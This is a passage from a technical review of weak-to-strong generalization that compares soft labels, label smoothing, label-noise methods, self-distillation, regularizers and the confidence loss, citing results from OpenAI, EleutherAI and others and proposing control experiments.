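| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

Full soft labels reduced the error by about 1 point on average, permuted labels by 0.4 and confidence weighting by 0.1. Furlanello and colleagues write that confidence weighting helped three of the four networks, but their figures show that it helped two, made no difference to one and increased the error of the largest. Permuting the labels, which scrambles the similarities between classes, removed more than half of the benefit of full soft labels. That part of the benefit is never present in a yes-or-no task.

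Confidence weighting also differs from using soft labels. It changes how much each example influences the student, but the target is still 100% probability on the labeled class, so it doesn't smooth the labels.

The full soft labels in this table were the students' only labels, so the setup resembles weak-to-strong training. The experiments also included teachers weaker than their students. A DenseNet-90-60 trained on the soft labels of a small network with a 25.32% error rate had an error rate of 18.49%. The same DenseNet had an error rate of 17.69% when trained on correct labels, so a student with no pretraining reached a PGR of about 0.90.

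But the teacher had already been trained on the correct labels for the images it labeled. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, so the soft labels contained nearly all the correct answers. The smallest teacher, with an error of 30.05%, probably memorized less, and its student recovered only 41% of the gap. The high PGR therefore can't be taken as a generic regularization effect. Weak-to-strong experiments avoid this problem by having the teacher label examples it wasn't trained on.

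Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, built artificial teachers, each with only some of the three parts. One teacher kept the real teacher's probability for the correct class and spread the rest evenly. Another used a fixed target for each class, based on how similar the classes were, with no information about individual images. All the students also received correct labels. The figures are averages of four runs.

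| Added to the correct labels | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.51% | 76.34% |
| Label smoothing | 73.87% | 76.83% |
| Similarities between classes | 74.30% | 76.95% |
| Teacher's confidence in the correct class | 75.08% | 77.00% |
| Similarities and confidence | 75.24% | 77.17% |
| Full teacher probabilities | 75.94% | 77.49% |

Label smoothing alone provided about 40% of the benefit of full distillation on both datasets. Letting confidence vary by example raised the share to 75% on CIFAR-100 and 57% on ImageNet. The artificial teachers also smooth the labels, so these shares overlap and don't add up to 100%.

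Tang and colleagues also tested an artificial dataset where the classes had no similarities. A student scored 38.5% with correct labels, 56.0% with full distillation and 57.1% with the confidence-only teacher. This experiment is their closest to a yes-or-no task, and confidence that varied by example was enough to produce the whole benefit. They also show mathematically that with two classes, distillation mainly rescales how strongly each example influences the student.

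This encouraging result may not carry over to soft labels in weak-to-strong training, because the artificial teacher's targets were built from its confidence in the *correct* class, which requires knowing which class is correct. Tang and colleagues warn that the teacher's highest probability, which Furlanello and colleagues used, has the opposite effect when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gives a wrong class 90%, its confidence in the correct class is at most 10%, so the example should get little weight, but using the highest probability gives it a lot.

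*Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) comes closest to a shuffled-confidence control. It repeats Furlanello and colleagues' confidence weighting on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, but shuffles the weights within each batch of images or replaces them with random numbers. It concludes that the teacher's confidence is not one of the effective components of distillation. That may well be true when every label is correct, since low confidence can't help identify wrong labels if there are none. The teacher's confidence could be much more useful with weak labels, of which perhaps a quarter are wrong.

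*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) finds that teachers trained with label smoothing are more accurate but produce worse students. Tang and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100, where smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy from 75.39% to 76.69% but lowered its student's from 76.00% to 75.02%. They attribute the student's drop to the loss of information about similar classes and to a change in the teacher's confidence that made it less useful for ranking examples by difficulty. These results would be hard to explain if soft labels worked only by smoothing.

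### When many of the labels are wrong

All of these students were trained on correct or nearly correct labels. Studies of label noise test smoothing on wrong labels, but the errors are usually random.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, replaced 20% of the training labels in three image datasets with labels drawn at random. Label smoothing improved test accuracy on all three. On ImageNet, the best smoothing rate they tried raised accuracy from 70.86% to 71.55%.

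They also checked the network's predictions on the mislabeled training images. On CIFAR-100, a network trained without smoothing predicted the true class for 39.9% of these images and the wrong label for 17.9%. With a smoothing rate of 0.2, it predicted the true class for 53.0% and the wrong label for 8.3%. Accuracy on the correctly labeled images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3%. So smoothing can help a network predict the true class despite wrong labels, even without pretraining. The network must have learned the right answers from the correctly labeled images, since the uniform distribution used in smoothing contains no information about the true class.

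This is surprising at first, because smoothing has the same average effect as adding more random errors. Lukasik and colleagues explain it as shrinkage. In linear regression on centered data, smoothing multiplies all the weights by 1 − α. This scaling alone changes no answers, as in the earlier example of halving a number. With cross-entropy, smoothing penalizes large outputs and can change which answer scores highest. In a two-class example, they mislabeled 5% of one class, which moved the decision boundary toward that class. Smoothing moved the boundary back, and so did an ordinary weight penalty.

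Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, found that this advantage can disappear, or reverse, when more of the labels are wrong. They allow the smoothing rate to be negative, which makes a label more extreme than 100%. For yes-or-no tasks where a share e of the labels has been flipped at random, the best rate in their theory is

r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

where r* is the best rate for correct labels. The result is negative whenever e is greater than r*/2. If a rate of 0.1 is best with correct labels, smoothing becomes harmful once more than 5% of them are wrong.

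For example, if r* is 0 and 30% of the labels are wrong, r is −1.5. A "yes" label then becomes a target of 1.75 for yes and −0.75 for no, and a "no" label becomes the reverse. Among many similar questions whose correct answer is yes, the average target for yes is 0.7 × 1.75 + 0.3 × (−0.75) = 1. The random errors had smoothed this average from 1 to 0.7, and the negative rate reverses that smoothing.

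On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, positive and negative smoothing worked about equally well. The best positive rate gave 88.88% accuracy and the best negative rate 88.94%, compared with 85.08% without smoothing. With 60% of the labels wrong, every positive rate did worse than no smoothing (75.34%), while the best negative rate gave 77.42%. On CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong, positive smoothing still helped, raising accuracy from 38.11% to 41.57%, but negative smoothing raised it to 46.46%.

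Negative smoothing is hard to train with. It sets a target above 100%, which a network's probability can never reach, so the loss has no minimum. Wei and colleagues sometimes started it from a network already trained on the ordinary labels. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* examined the method again in 2024 and could not reproduce the experiments.

In *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that more noise calls for more smoothing. If 70% of the labels are correct, their best target gives the labeled class a probability of 70%. But they assume that the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and they judge it by its loss. Such a network is right 70% of the time at any level of smoothing. Its average loss is 0.61 if it is always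 70% confident and 0.93 if it is always 95% confident, so smoothing lowers the loss from its mistakes without correcting any of them.

Wei and colleagues' formula instead describes a student that averages over similar questions, for which more smoothing only weakens a signal that the errors have already weakened. The two results are compatible because they describe different students, one that memorizes and one that averages. PGR is usually computed from accuracy, so the benefit that Chen and colleagues describe wouldn't raise it.

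Real students probably do some of each, so the effect of smoothing on weak labels is uncertain. The teachers' error rates are often well above Wei and colleagues' threshold. The confidence loss in the OpenAI experiments also made students more confident, and it raised PGR. But both theories assume random errors. If the teacher consistently mislabels sarcastic reviews, no rate of smoothing, positive or negative, makes the average label for those reviews correct.

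### Students no stronger than their teachers

Furlanello and colleagues' DenseNet students outperformed teachers with the same architecture, so a student can surpass its teacher without being a stronger model. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) analyzes this kind of training, called self-distillation, as regularization that grows stronger over repeated rounds, and its experiments on deep networks were consistent with that analysis.

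Repeated distillation helps only up to a point. When Furlanello and colleagues trained a series of DenseNet-90-60 networks, each on the outputs of the one before, the error fell from 17.69% to 16.62% and then 16.44%, before rising to 16.72%. The last increase is small enough to be chance, but theory predicts that the error will eventually rise.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) proves this for linear regression with more weights than examples. The original model learns from correct labels with noise added. Each later model has the same form and learns only from the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs, which makes the setup closer to weak-to-strong training than most distillation experiments are.

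As in Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, each round keeps only the part of the previous model that affects predictions on the new inputs. Noise points in all directions, so each round removes a good share of it. More of the signal survives if it lies in a direction along which the inputs vary a lot, because the new inputs then nearly always cover that direction, but each round still removes a little. If the inputs vary s times as much along that direction as along the others, and the ratio of weights to examples is 1 + τ, the share of the signal left after t rounds of self-training is (s/(s + τ))^(t + 1). The error from noise falls by a factor of about 1 + τ per round.

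Suppose there are twice as many weights as examples, s is 25, the correct outputs have a variance of 1 and the label noise has a variance of 0.25. The formulas then give these squared errors:

| Rounds of self-training | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.006 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
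| 20 | 0.001 | 0.315 | 0.316 |

One round nearly halves the error, and four rounds cut it by 80%, but after 20 rounds the model is worse than the original. Wu and colleagues see a parallel with weak-to-strong training, where a student may remove the teacher's noise and keep its reliable signal. But the student here has no more capacity than its teacher and no other source of knowledge, so the whole gain is a generic regularization effect.

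Any attempt to measure what the stronger student knew should therefore include a student the same size as the teacher. The teacher's own training also matters. Lukasik and colleagues tested self-distillation with 20% random label errors, adding smoothing to either the teacher or the student. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the teacher raised a ResNet-32 student's accuracy from 80.4% to 87.0%, while smoothing the student instead raised it to 85.7%. On CIFAR-100, smoothing the teacher raised it from 64.0% to 64.5%, and smoothing the student made no real difference. This reverses the earlier finding that smoothed teachers make worse students, presumably because these teachers had wrong labels that they could overfit without smoothing. It is also another reason to regularize the teacher properly before interpreting a student's gain.

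### Controls for weak-to-strong training

Measuring the effect of soft labels in a yes-or-no task would require four sets of labels from the same teacher, each used with the same student, examples, number of epochs and rule for choosing a checkpoint.

| Student's labels | Smoothing | Varying confidence | Confidence matches the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original soft labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
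| Shuffled confidences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardened and uniformly smoothed | Yes | No | No |
| Hardened | No | No | No |

Hardening replaces each soft label with the teacher's more likely answer. Comparing students trained on hardened and original labels shows the total effect of soft labels, but not the reason for it.

Uniform smoothing then adds the same amount of uncertainty to every hardened label. One natural choice is the amount that matches the average entropy of the original labels, where entropy, −Σ q(c) log q(c), measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose the teacher is 95% confident on half the examples and 55% confident on the rest. The entropies are 0.199 and 0.688, with an average of 0.443. A label that gives its class about 84% has the same entropy, which corresponds to a smoothing rate of 0.32. Matching the teacher's average confidence of 75% instead would take a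 rate of 0.5, so it's worth trying both.

Shuffling avoids this choice. The researchers would randomly reassign the teacher's confidences among the examples it labels "yes", and separately among those it labels "no". Every example keeps its answer and the set of confidences stays the same, so the average confidence and the average entropy both match exactly. Shuffling within each answer also preserves any tendency of the teacher to be more confident in "yes" than in "no". The only change is that low confidence no longer marks the examples where the teacher was unsure.

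Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so shuffled labels train the student, on average, toward the same targets as uniform smoothing at each class's average confidence. If a student trained on shuffled labels differed much from one trained with uniform smoothing, the cause would have to be the extra randomness from shuffling or the particular smoothing rate.

Suppose a teacher is 70% accurate, and students trained on its labels reach 74% with hardened labels, 75% with uniformly smoothed or shuffled labels, and 78% with the original labels. Smoothing then adds 1 point, and information about which labels are doubtful adds 3. The other 4 points, from 70% to 74%, must come from something else, such as averaging, short training or latent knowledge. Even the 3 points could depend partly on pretraining, since the student needs good features to combine a doubtful label with more reliable ones on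 similar questions. Training a student the same size as the teacher on the same four sets of labels would help to check this.

No weak-to-strong study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this set of controls. Some recent methods use information about which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small model on correctly labeled examples to predict, from the teacher's internal features, whether each weak label is right. The student then trains only on the labels rated most likely to be right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the student can already answer a question, and uses weak labels selectively. With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, removing either that classifier or a separate step that smooths the weak labels over a graph lowered accuracy and PGR. Smoothing over a graph differs from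 label smoothing, and neither paper isolates the effect of an ordinary soft label.

Research outside weak-to-strong training doesn't clearly predict whether soft or hard labels will work better. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), a survey, reports that soft labels lead to better generalization, calibration and robustness than hard ones. But *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes hard labels as the dominant choice when a network generates labels for unlabeled images. It also reports that some studies favor soft labels, while others have to take precautions against trivial solutions.

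The answer may also depend on the teacher. A teacher that is 99% confident on nearly every example produces soft labels that are almost hard, so all four students would be about the same. With a well-calibrated teacher, whose answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, the students could differ much more. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that calibration has been studied too little in this setting. Reporting the average entropy of the weak labels, along with the teacher's confidence on its right and wrong answers, would at least show whether soft labels could have contributed much to a given gain.

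## Weight penalties, added noise and noise-robust losses

If the student's gain came mainly from regularization, adding more should help until the student has the right amount. Burns and colleagues tried many standard regularization methods, and nearly all failed to improve on plain finetuning, but this is weaker evidence against the regularization account than it seems.

In the earlier shrinkage example, halving the teacher's noisy estimate halves its expected squared error, and the whole gain comes from shrinkage. But a researcher who starts with a shrinkage factor of 0.5, then tries 0.45 and 0.4, sees the error rise from 0.5 to 0.505 and 0.52, and might conclude that shrinkage is useless. To measure how much of a student's gain depends on regularization, researchers have to remove regularization, because adding more to a student that already has enough can't show this.

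### Regularizers that did not help

Burns and colleagues list their failed attempts in an appendix:

- Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero at every step, gave no significant improvement. Neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows only a simple, low-rank change to each layer's weights. It gave no improvement, even after the researchers tried a range of ranks.
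- Keeping a running average of the student's weights during training gave no improvement.
- Training a linear classifier on the frozen pretrained features before finetuning the whole model, to avoid damaging those features, gave no improvement.
- Penalizing the student for changing its answer when a question was rephrased gave no improvement on the NLP datasets they tried.
- The generalized cross-entropy loss, which reduces the influence of labels that the student finds unlikely, was no better than ordinary cross-entropy.
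- Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at predicting the teacher's labels, especially early in training, but no more accurate in the end.

The last result shows that hindering imitation is not enough. Random flips weaken every pattern in the labels by the same factor, so they don't make the correct pattern easier to learn relative to the teacher's systematic errors.

Burns and colleagues say that they did not tune these methods optimally, and some may hardly have regularized the students. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, both ordinary values for finetuning, weight decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1% over a thousand steps. A coefficient ten times as large would shrink them by 1%.

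The students may also have had enough regularization already. Their training was short, and Burns and colleagues point out that the students were bad at imitating weak labels to begin with. Liu and colleagues describe another possible reason. In their regression model, if the pretrained features occupy only a few dimensions, pretraining supplies the regularization, and a student with no explicit penalty is already close to optimally regularized. If the features also extend weakly into many other dimensions, the student needs a penalty or early stopping to avoid fitting the teacher's noise.

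The failures are evidence against one version of the regularization account, in which students fall short of the strong ceiling mainly because they need more ordinary regularization. There was plenty of room for improvement, so if this version were true, it would be surprising for so many different methods to fail. But we can infer little from the failures about where the existing gain comes from.

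Burns and colleagues also tried training students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The teachers' confidence was typically well calibrated, so the selected labels should have been more accurate than average. Training on fewer and easier examples presumably canceled out that advantage.

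### Label noise that changes at every step

Random label noise can sometimes act as a useful regularizer. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analyze a training method that flips each label with a small probability. The underlying labels are all correct, and the method draws new flips at every step.

Each input in their model has two patches, one with a signal that determines the label and one with noise unique to that input. When the signal is weak enough, a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way memorizes the noise patches. Its training loss falls almost to zero, but it still misclassifies at least 24% of new inputs. With random flips, the training loss never gets close to zero, yet the test error becomes tiny if the inputs have enough dimensions.

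The flips help because they push hardest against confident predictions. Suppose the network has memorized an example and gives its correct label a probability of 99%. An unflipped label pushes this probability up with a strength of 0.01, while a flipped one pushes it down with a strength of 0.99. At a flip rate of 10%, the average push is

0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.99 = −0.09

so the network becomes less confident, until it settles at around 90%. Without flips, the network almost stops learning once it has memorized the noise, because its loss is nearly zero. With flips, it keeps learning, and the signal continues to grow because all the examples share it.

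Randomly flipping labels is, on average, equivalent to label smoothing, with a flip rate of 10% corresponding to a smoothing rate of 0.2. Huang and colleagues note that the two methods can still train a network differently because the flips also add randomness. In their tests on a subset of CIFAR-10, the advantage of random flips over ordinary training grew as they added more noise to the images.

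The errors in weak labels don't change during training, so a student that sees the same wrong label repeatedly can eventually memorize it. It can't memorize label flips that change at every step. This difference disappears in a single epoch, when the student sees each example only once, but then there is also little memorization for the flips to prevent. OpenAI's NLP students trained for only two epochs, so it is not surprising that added noise didn't help them. The analysis is no reason to think that a teacher's own mistakes are good for the student.

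### Noise-robust losses

Generalized cross-entropy makes a student less sensitive to labels that look wrong to it. If the student gives the labeled class a probability of p, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p.

Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the student toward a label with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gives that label. Generalized cross-entropy multiplies this by p^q. With q = 0.7, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.12 when p is 5%, but only from 0.40 to 0.28 when p is 60%. Labels that the student strongly disagrees with therefore have little effect on training.

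This works only if the student's probabilities already contain useful information. If they are all close to 50%, as they may be early in finetuning, the loss shrinks the gradient from every example by about the same amount and mainly slows training. That may be one reason it did not help in OpenAI's experiments.

Liu and colleagues got better results by using generalized cross-entropy in a second round of training. They first trained image models on weak labels in the ordinary way, then retrained each student on the teacher's labels for only the examples on which the student was most confident. Across four datasets with spurious correlations, each with two kinds of imbalance, average accuracy was 0.5 to 3.5 points higher when they retrained with generalized rather than ordinary cross-entropy. Selecting confident examples instead of using them all added 2.7 to 5.1 points, so the selection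 usually mattered more than the loss. The full method beat plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, tested a wider range of losses. They trained GPT-2 models on labels from smaller GPT-2 models using six f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The two datasets covered whether chatbot replies were harmless or helpful. With the original weak labels, most of the losses did about as well as cross-entropy.

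The differences became clearer when the researchers inverted 10% to 40% of the weak labels at random. Cross-entropy then did much worse, while a loss based on the Hellinger distance held up best. This loss has an upper limit, so a single bad label can't dominate training as it can with cross-entropy. (They also report advantages over cross-entropy with 50% of the labels inverted, but such labels contain no information about the right answer, so those results are hard to interpret.)

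Protection against random errors made little difference until the researchers introduced such errors themselves. Random errors were probably not the main factor that limited the original students' performance, perhaps because a single epoch of training had already averaged most of them out.

### The confidence loss

The most successful method on OpenAI's NLP tasks trains the student partly on its own answers. Its loss is

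(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own hard answer)

where CE is cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the student's answer. This is the same as training on a single mixed label:

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own hard answer

Label smoothing has the same formula, except that it uses a uniform distribution instead of the student's answer.

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student answers "yes", the target for "yes" at α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825, so training favors the student's answer over the teacher's.

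Whatever the weak label, the target for the student's answer is at least α. Once α reaches 0.5, which happens after about 13% of training for the largest students, the weak label on an example can no longer make the target favor the opposite answer. The student therefore has to learn what the task is from the weak labels before that point. Afterward, its answers largely reinforce themselves, although training on other examples can still change them.

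Burns and colleagues relate the confidence loss to the bootstrapping loss that Scott Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014 for training on noisy labels. That loss also mixes the given labels with the network's own predictions, and it does not require the student to be stronger than its teacher. A student's early answers may be right because of pretraining, but networks trained from random weights also tend to learn shared patterns before exceptions, so a gain from the confidence loss does not prove elicitation.

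The pattern of results still fits elicitation well. The loss roughly tripled median PGR for the largest student with the smallest teacher, but for smaller students it was slightly worse than plain finetuning. Reinforcing a student's own answers should help most when those answers are much better than the teacher's, which is more likely with larger pretrained models. But part of the difference may come from α, which was also higher for the largest students.

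The results also test the label smoothing explanation. The confidence loss pushes predictions away from 50%, the opposite of smoothing. If smoothing were the main source of the gain, this loss should do harm, but it helped the largest students.

But the confidence loss does more than undo smoothing. When student and teacher agree on an answer that the teacher gives 70%, the target at α = 0.75 rises to 92.5%, the opposite of smoothing. When they disagree, the target switches to the student's answer. The benefit of these corrections could outweigh any harm from extra confidence, and negative label smoothing can help with random errors even without them. The results show that a large gain doesn't require predictions close to uniform, but they don't measure how much smoothing contributes to plain finetuning. They also aren't evidence against regularization in general, since the confidence loss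 itself keeps the student from fitting the weak labels exactly.

The method also gives the student information about the approximate class balance. Burns and colleagues converted the student's probabilities into hard answers by setting a threshold for each batch so that exactly half the answers were yes. This was close to the correct proportion because the classes in their NLP datasets were approximately balanced.

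Knowing the proportion of yes answers can be valuable. Suppose half the true answers are yes, and a student ranks every true yes above every true no but gives 70% of the examples a probability above one half. Moving the threshold to the median raises its accuracy from 80% to 100% without any new knowledge about individual questions. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets but improved results significantly in a few. They also got negative results with simpler confidence losses when the classes were highly imbalanced or when they left out the balancing. A useful control would be to finetune a student normally and then move its threshold to the median.

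Later comparisons have been less favorable to the confidence loss. In 12 comparisons by Xu and colleagues with GPT-2 and Qwen models, it beat ordinary cross-entropy only seven times, by at most 1.7 points. It won all six comparisons on a helpfulness dataset, where students trained with cross-entropy were 66% to 68% accurate, but only one of six on a harmlessness dataset, where they were 93% to 96% accurate. Symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second term with the label and the prediction swapped, beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. Xu and colleagues' theory nevertheless seems to support the confidence loss, because their upper bound on the student's cross-entropy error falls as the student's predictions become more certain, other things being equal.

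### The EleutherAI experiments

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with the models from its replication, Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover.

The evidence for a typical benefit is weak, however. EleutherAI's two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, where a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favorable if the loss made no difference. Counting only wins and losses makes the evidence look stronger, since a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only 1.3% of the time. That calculation ignores the size of each difference, which EleutherAI's tests take into account. It also assumes that the datasets are independent, which isn't fully true because two of them, for example, are versions of SciQ.

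A small effect at this scale would be consistent with OpenAI's results, because EleutherAI estimates that its models fall in the size range where the confidence loss made little difference for Burns and colleagues. If GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and training compute grows with the square of model size, an 8-billion-parameter student corresponds to about 0.0016% of GPT-4's compute. EleutherAI also scored its models by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks examples, so an improvement that came only from moving the decision threshold would not change the score.

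Two other changes to the loss were not convincingly better than cross-entropy either. One penalized uncertain predictions directly, and the other skipped examples on which the student was already confident.

EleutherAI then tried what it calls strong-to-strong training. The trained student relabeled its own training examples, and a fresh copy of Llama trained on the new labels. Two rounds gave no consistent improvement. Each round should filter out some noise, as in self-distillation, so one might expect a student with too little regularization to improve. But systematic errors the first student has learned would pass to the next.

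The last experiments varied regularization directly. EleutherAI used the teacher's labels to train simple classifiers, called probes, on the pretrained Llama model's internal features. One type answered each question by a vote among its k nearest neighbors, similar to the method described earlier. The other was logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. Increasing k or the penalty makes a probe more regularized.

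Regularization helped these probes only up to a point. Results on most datasets got steadily worse as k rose above 50, although a few improved. Logistic regression failed on some datasets, and where it worked, it did best with a penalty of around 0.01. EleutherAI used the probes to answer the test questions, to remove the 10% of weak labels that a probe disagreed with most, and to relabel all the student's training examples. These methods occasionally beat ordinary weak-to-strong training but did worse overall, with very poor results on many datasets.

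EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning on weak labels may already draw out almost all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks, which would explain why nothing else helped. Another possible explanation is that the default students were already near the best amount of regularization, since they used LoRA and early stopping. Most of the changes also relied on the student's existing answers or features, which can't correct an error if they lead to the same wrong answer.

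The failure of a few methods is weak evidence that a student has no more capability to elicit. With OpenAI's largest students, the confidence loss recovered much more of the gap than plain finetuning, so plain finetuning had not elicited everything. At Anthropic, AI agents found a method that did far better than the ones researchers had tuned by hand, using the same models and data. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

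## Testing whether the student already knew the task

EleutherAI suggested that plain finetuning had already drawn out nearly everything its student knew. This is hard to check by changing the loss, because the student's knowledge stays the same. A more direct test is to keep the labels fixed and change what the student knows. If the gain comes from latent knowledge, it should be smaller in a student that has less of it.

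### Students from earlier in pretraining

Some developers of open language models publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining. A model's checkpoints all have the same size and architecture, so they differ only in what they have learned. Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as teachers. The students learned to predict which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, or which was more harmless. Each student trained for one epoch on 4,000 weak labels, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

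Students from the earliest pretraining checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat their teachers. With further pretraining, student accuracy rose past the teacher's, then leveled off with some fluctuation.

Those 15 checkpoints cover less than 3% of pretraining. Pythia's developers released the untrained model, ten checkpoints from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000, so the 15th comes at step 4,000. The student with random weights failed, but a small part of the full pretraining run was enough for a student to start beating its teacher.

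This is good evidence that language models need some pretraining to benefit from weak labels. It is less useful for measuring the generic regularization effect, because the early checkpoints lack knowledge of language as well as knowledge of the task. (Random feature students can beat their teachers without pretraining, but only on tasks that suit their architecture.)

Comparing each student with its own strong ceiling would help. Suppose the teacher is 65% accurate. An early checkpoint that reaches 55% when trained on weak labels and 56% on correct ones can't learn the task from either set of labels. A checkpoint that reaches 65% on weak labels and 75% on correct ones can learn the task but does no better than its teacher when trained on weak labels. The second result would be much better evidence that the student lacked latent knowledge. Yao and colleagues trained ceiling models, but their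 main plots compare the students only with the teacher.

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on correct labels, using the last-layer features of each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the probes' accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and task. They take this as a sign that the gain depends on how clearly the model learned to represent the relevant concepts during pretraining. But they describe the students as linear layers on frozen pretrained models too. A probe and a student would then be nearly the same classifier trained on different labels, so better features should help both.

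They report that the probes predicted the students' accuracy better than the model's ordinary evaluation loss did. The advantage was clear for Pythia, where the probes explained 66% and 90% of the variation on the two tasks, compared with 37% and 26% for the loss. For OLMo on helpfulness, the two were about equal, at 45% and 44%.

### What the student could do before training

Prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights, can also test whether the student knows the task before it is trained on any weak labels. Zero-shot prompting gives the student a description of the task, and 5-shot prompting adds five labeled examples.

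Burns and colleagues compared zero-shot and 5-shot prompting with finetuning on seven NLP tasks, using correct labels for both the prompt examples and the finetuning data. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes but much better in the largest models, where 5-shot prompting rivaled finetuning on many tasks. The largest models evidently already had most of the relevant knowledge.

The researchers then put five weak labels in the prompt instead. This worked less well than five correct labels, but for the largest students it matched or beat plain finetuning on weak labels. That is hard to explain without latent knowledge. Five labels are too few for averaging to cancel much error, and with a 70% accurate teacher there is only a 17% chance that all five are right. Early stopping and weight penalties can't have helped, since prompting involves no training. The result doesn't prove that the finetuned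 students used the same knowledge, but it would be strange if they had it and didn't use it.

Many of these tasks may have appeared in the pretraining data in some form. Burns and colleagues suspect that this helps prompting more than finetuning.

The student's accuracy before training also affects how we should interpret its PGR. Suppose the teacher is 65% accurate, the strong ceiling is 85%, and the student is already 78% accurate with a simple prompt. If the student's accuracy stays at 78% after training on weak labels, its PGR is 0.65. This is elicitation, because finetuning got the student to give right answers that came from pretraining. But training on the weak labels did no better than a prompt with no labels. If training had lowered the student's accuracy to 74%, its PGR would still be 0.45.

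Training on weak labels left some of the chess students described earlier below their own zero-shot accuracy. Such a student can still score higher than its teacher, so a positive PGR alone doesn't show that the labels helped.

Finetuning on correct labels can also fail to bring out more ability than the model already shows zero-shot. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models beat their zero-shot baseline on the test set overall, but matched it or did slightly worse on the hardest puzzles. Finetuning seems to have shifted them toward easy puzzles.

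### Separating the student's knowledge from the teacher's

A student may also improve because its teacher has knowledge that it lacks. Goel and colleagues tried to separate this from elicitation, using four teachers with about 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 NLP tasks with the confidence loss, and measured each student's starting accuracy by training a classifier on top of the pretrained model.

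On average, the students started at 75.1% and their teachers were at 79.2%. Weak-to-strong training raised the students to 82.5%, while finetuning on correct labels raised them to 86.3%, so the PGR was about 0.46. The students improved by 7.4 points, but a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have improved by 4.1.

Goel and colleagues then sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and an "elicited" model each answered correctly. The elicited model was the same strong model finetuned on correct labels. They credit the student's correct answers to elicitation if only the elicited model was right, and to knowledge passed on by the teacher if only the teacher was right.

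The shares of questions in the table are estimates calculated from the two models' average accuracies and the share of questions that at least one of them got right (89.2%).

| Teacher | Elicited model | Share of questions | Student's accuracy | Contribution to student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% | 74 points |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% | 7 points |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% | 1 point |
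| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | About 12% | 1 point |

By this estimate, elicitation added about 7 points to the student's accuracy and the teacher's separate knowledge added about 1. The contributions are approximate and add up to slightly more than the reported 82.5%, because the student's accuracies are averages over tasks with different shares.

The 7 points probably include some generic regularization, since a student that only averaged out its teacher's random errors would also correct the teacher's answers to some of the questions that only the elicited model gets right. Goel and colleagues do account for random changes in a model's answers. They found that finetuning on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of the answers, which could explain nearly all of the 12% in the last row. But averaging corrects errors much more reliably than random changes do. Repeating the analysis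 with a student the same size as its teacher would show how many of the 7 points remain.

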